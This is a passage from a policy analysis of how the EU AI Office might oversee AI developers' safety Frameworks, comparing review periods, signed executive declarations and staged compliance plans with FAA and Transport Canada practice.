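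The same period could still be useful if the office's silence had no legal effect, because the developer would know when to expect comments and the office could still raise a problem later. Developers would have less certainty than acceptance gives them, but this would be safer for an office that is still learning how to judge these documents.

A signed declaration would make a named person responsible. As in the FAA's procedure, a senior executive could state that the company has implemented its Framework and that the Framework meets the Code. The executive would have a reason to ask difficult questions before signing, such as whether the company had run all the tests it promised. A false statement could also help the Commission show that a breach was intentional or negligent.

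But the authority learns little from a signed declaration. Boeing's leaders had signed a policy committing the company to a positive safety culture, while people on the production line could not say what an SMS was. The groups that wrote to the EU complain that the Act relies too much on what developers say about themselves, so a declaration alone would not satisfy them. A declaration would work better with an early visit or a request for evidence. The FAA's rule for charter companies permits these checks but does not schedule them.

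A staged plan suits a company that has part of a system and needs time for the rest. Suppose a developer has good tiers for cyber attack but none for manipulation. It could agree to draft tiers by March, try them on an existing model by June and have outsiders review the results by September. The AI Office would approve the dates and check each step, as Transport Canada did with its first 74 companies. The office would not have to decide in advance which tiers were best, so the objection about unsettled methods applies less to this option.

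The Commission may already have a way to make such a plan binding in a serious case. Under Article 93 of the Act, if a provider in talks with the Commission over possible enforcement measures offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is closer to acceptance than anything that happens to an ordinary Framework, but it is available only once the Commission is considering action against the provider.

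Staged plans would also require the most work from the AI Office's staff. In Canada, similar reviews took inspectors away from their other inspections. The office could limit this work by asking for a plan only where a completeness check finds something missing.
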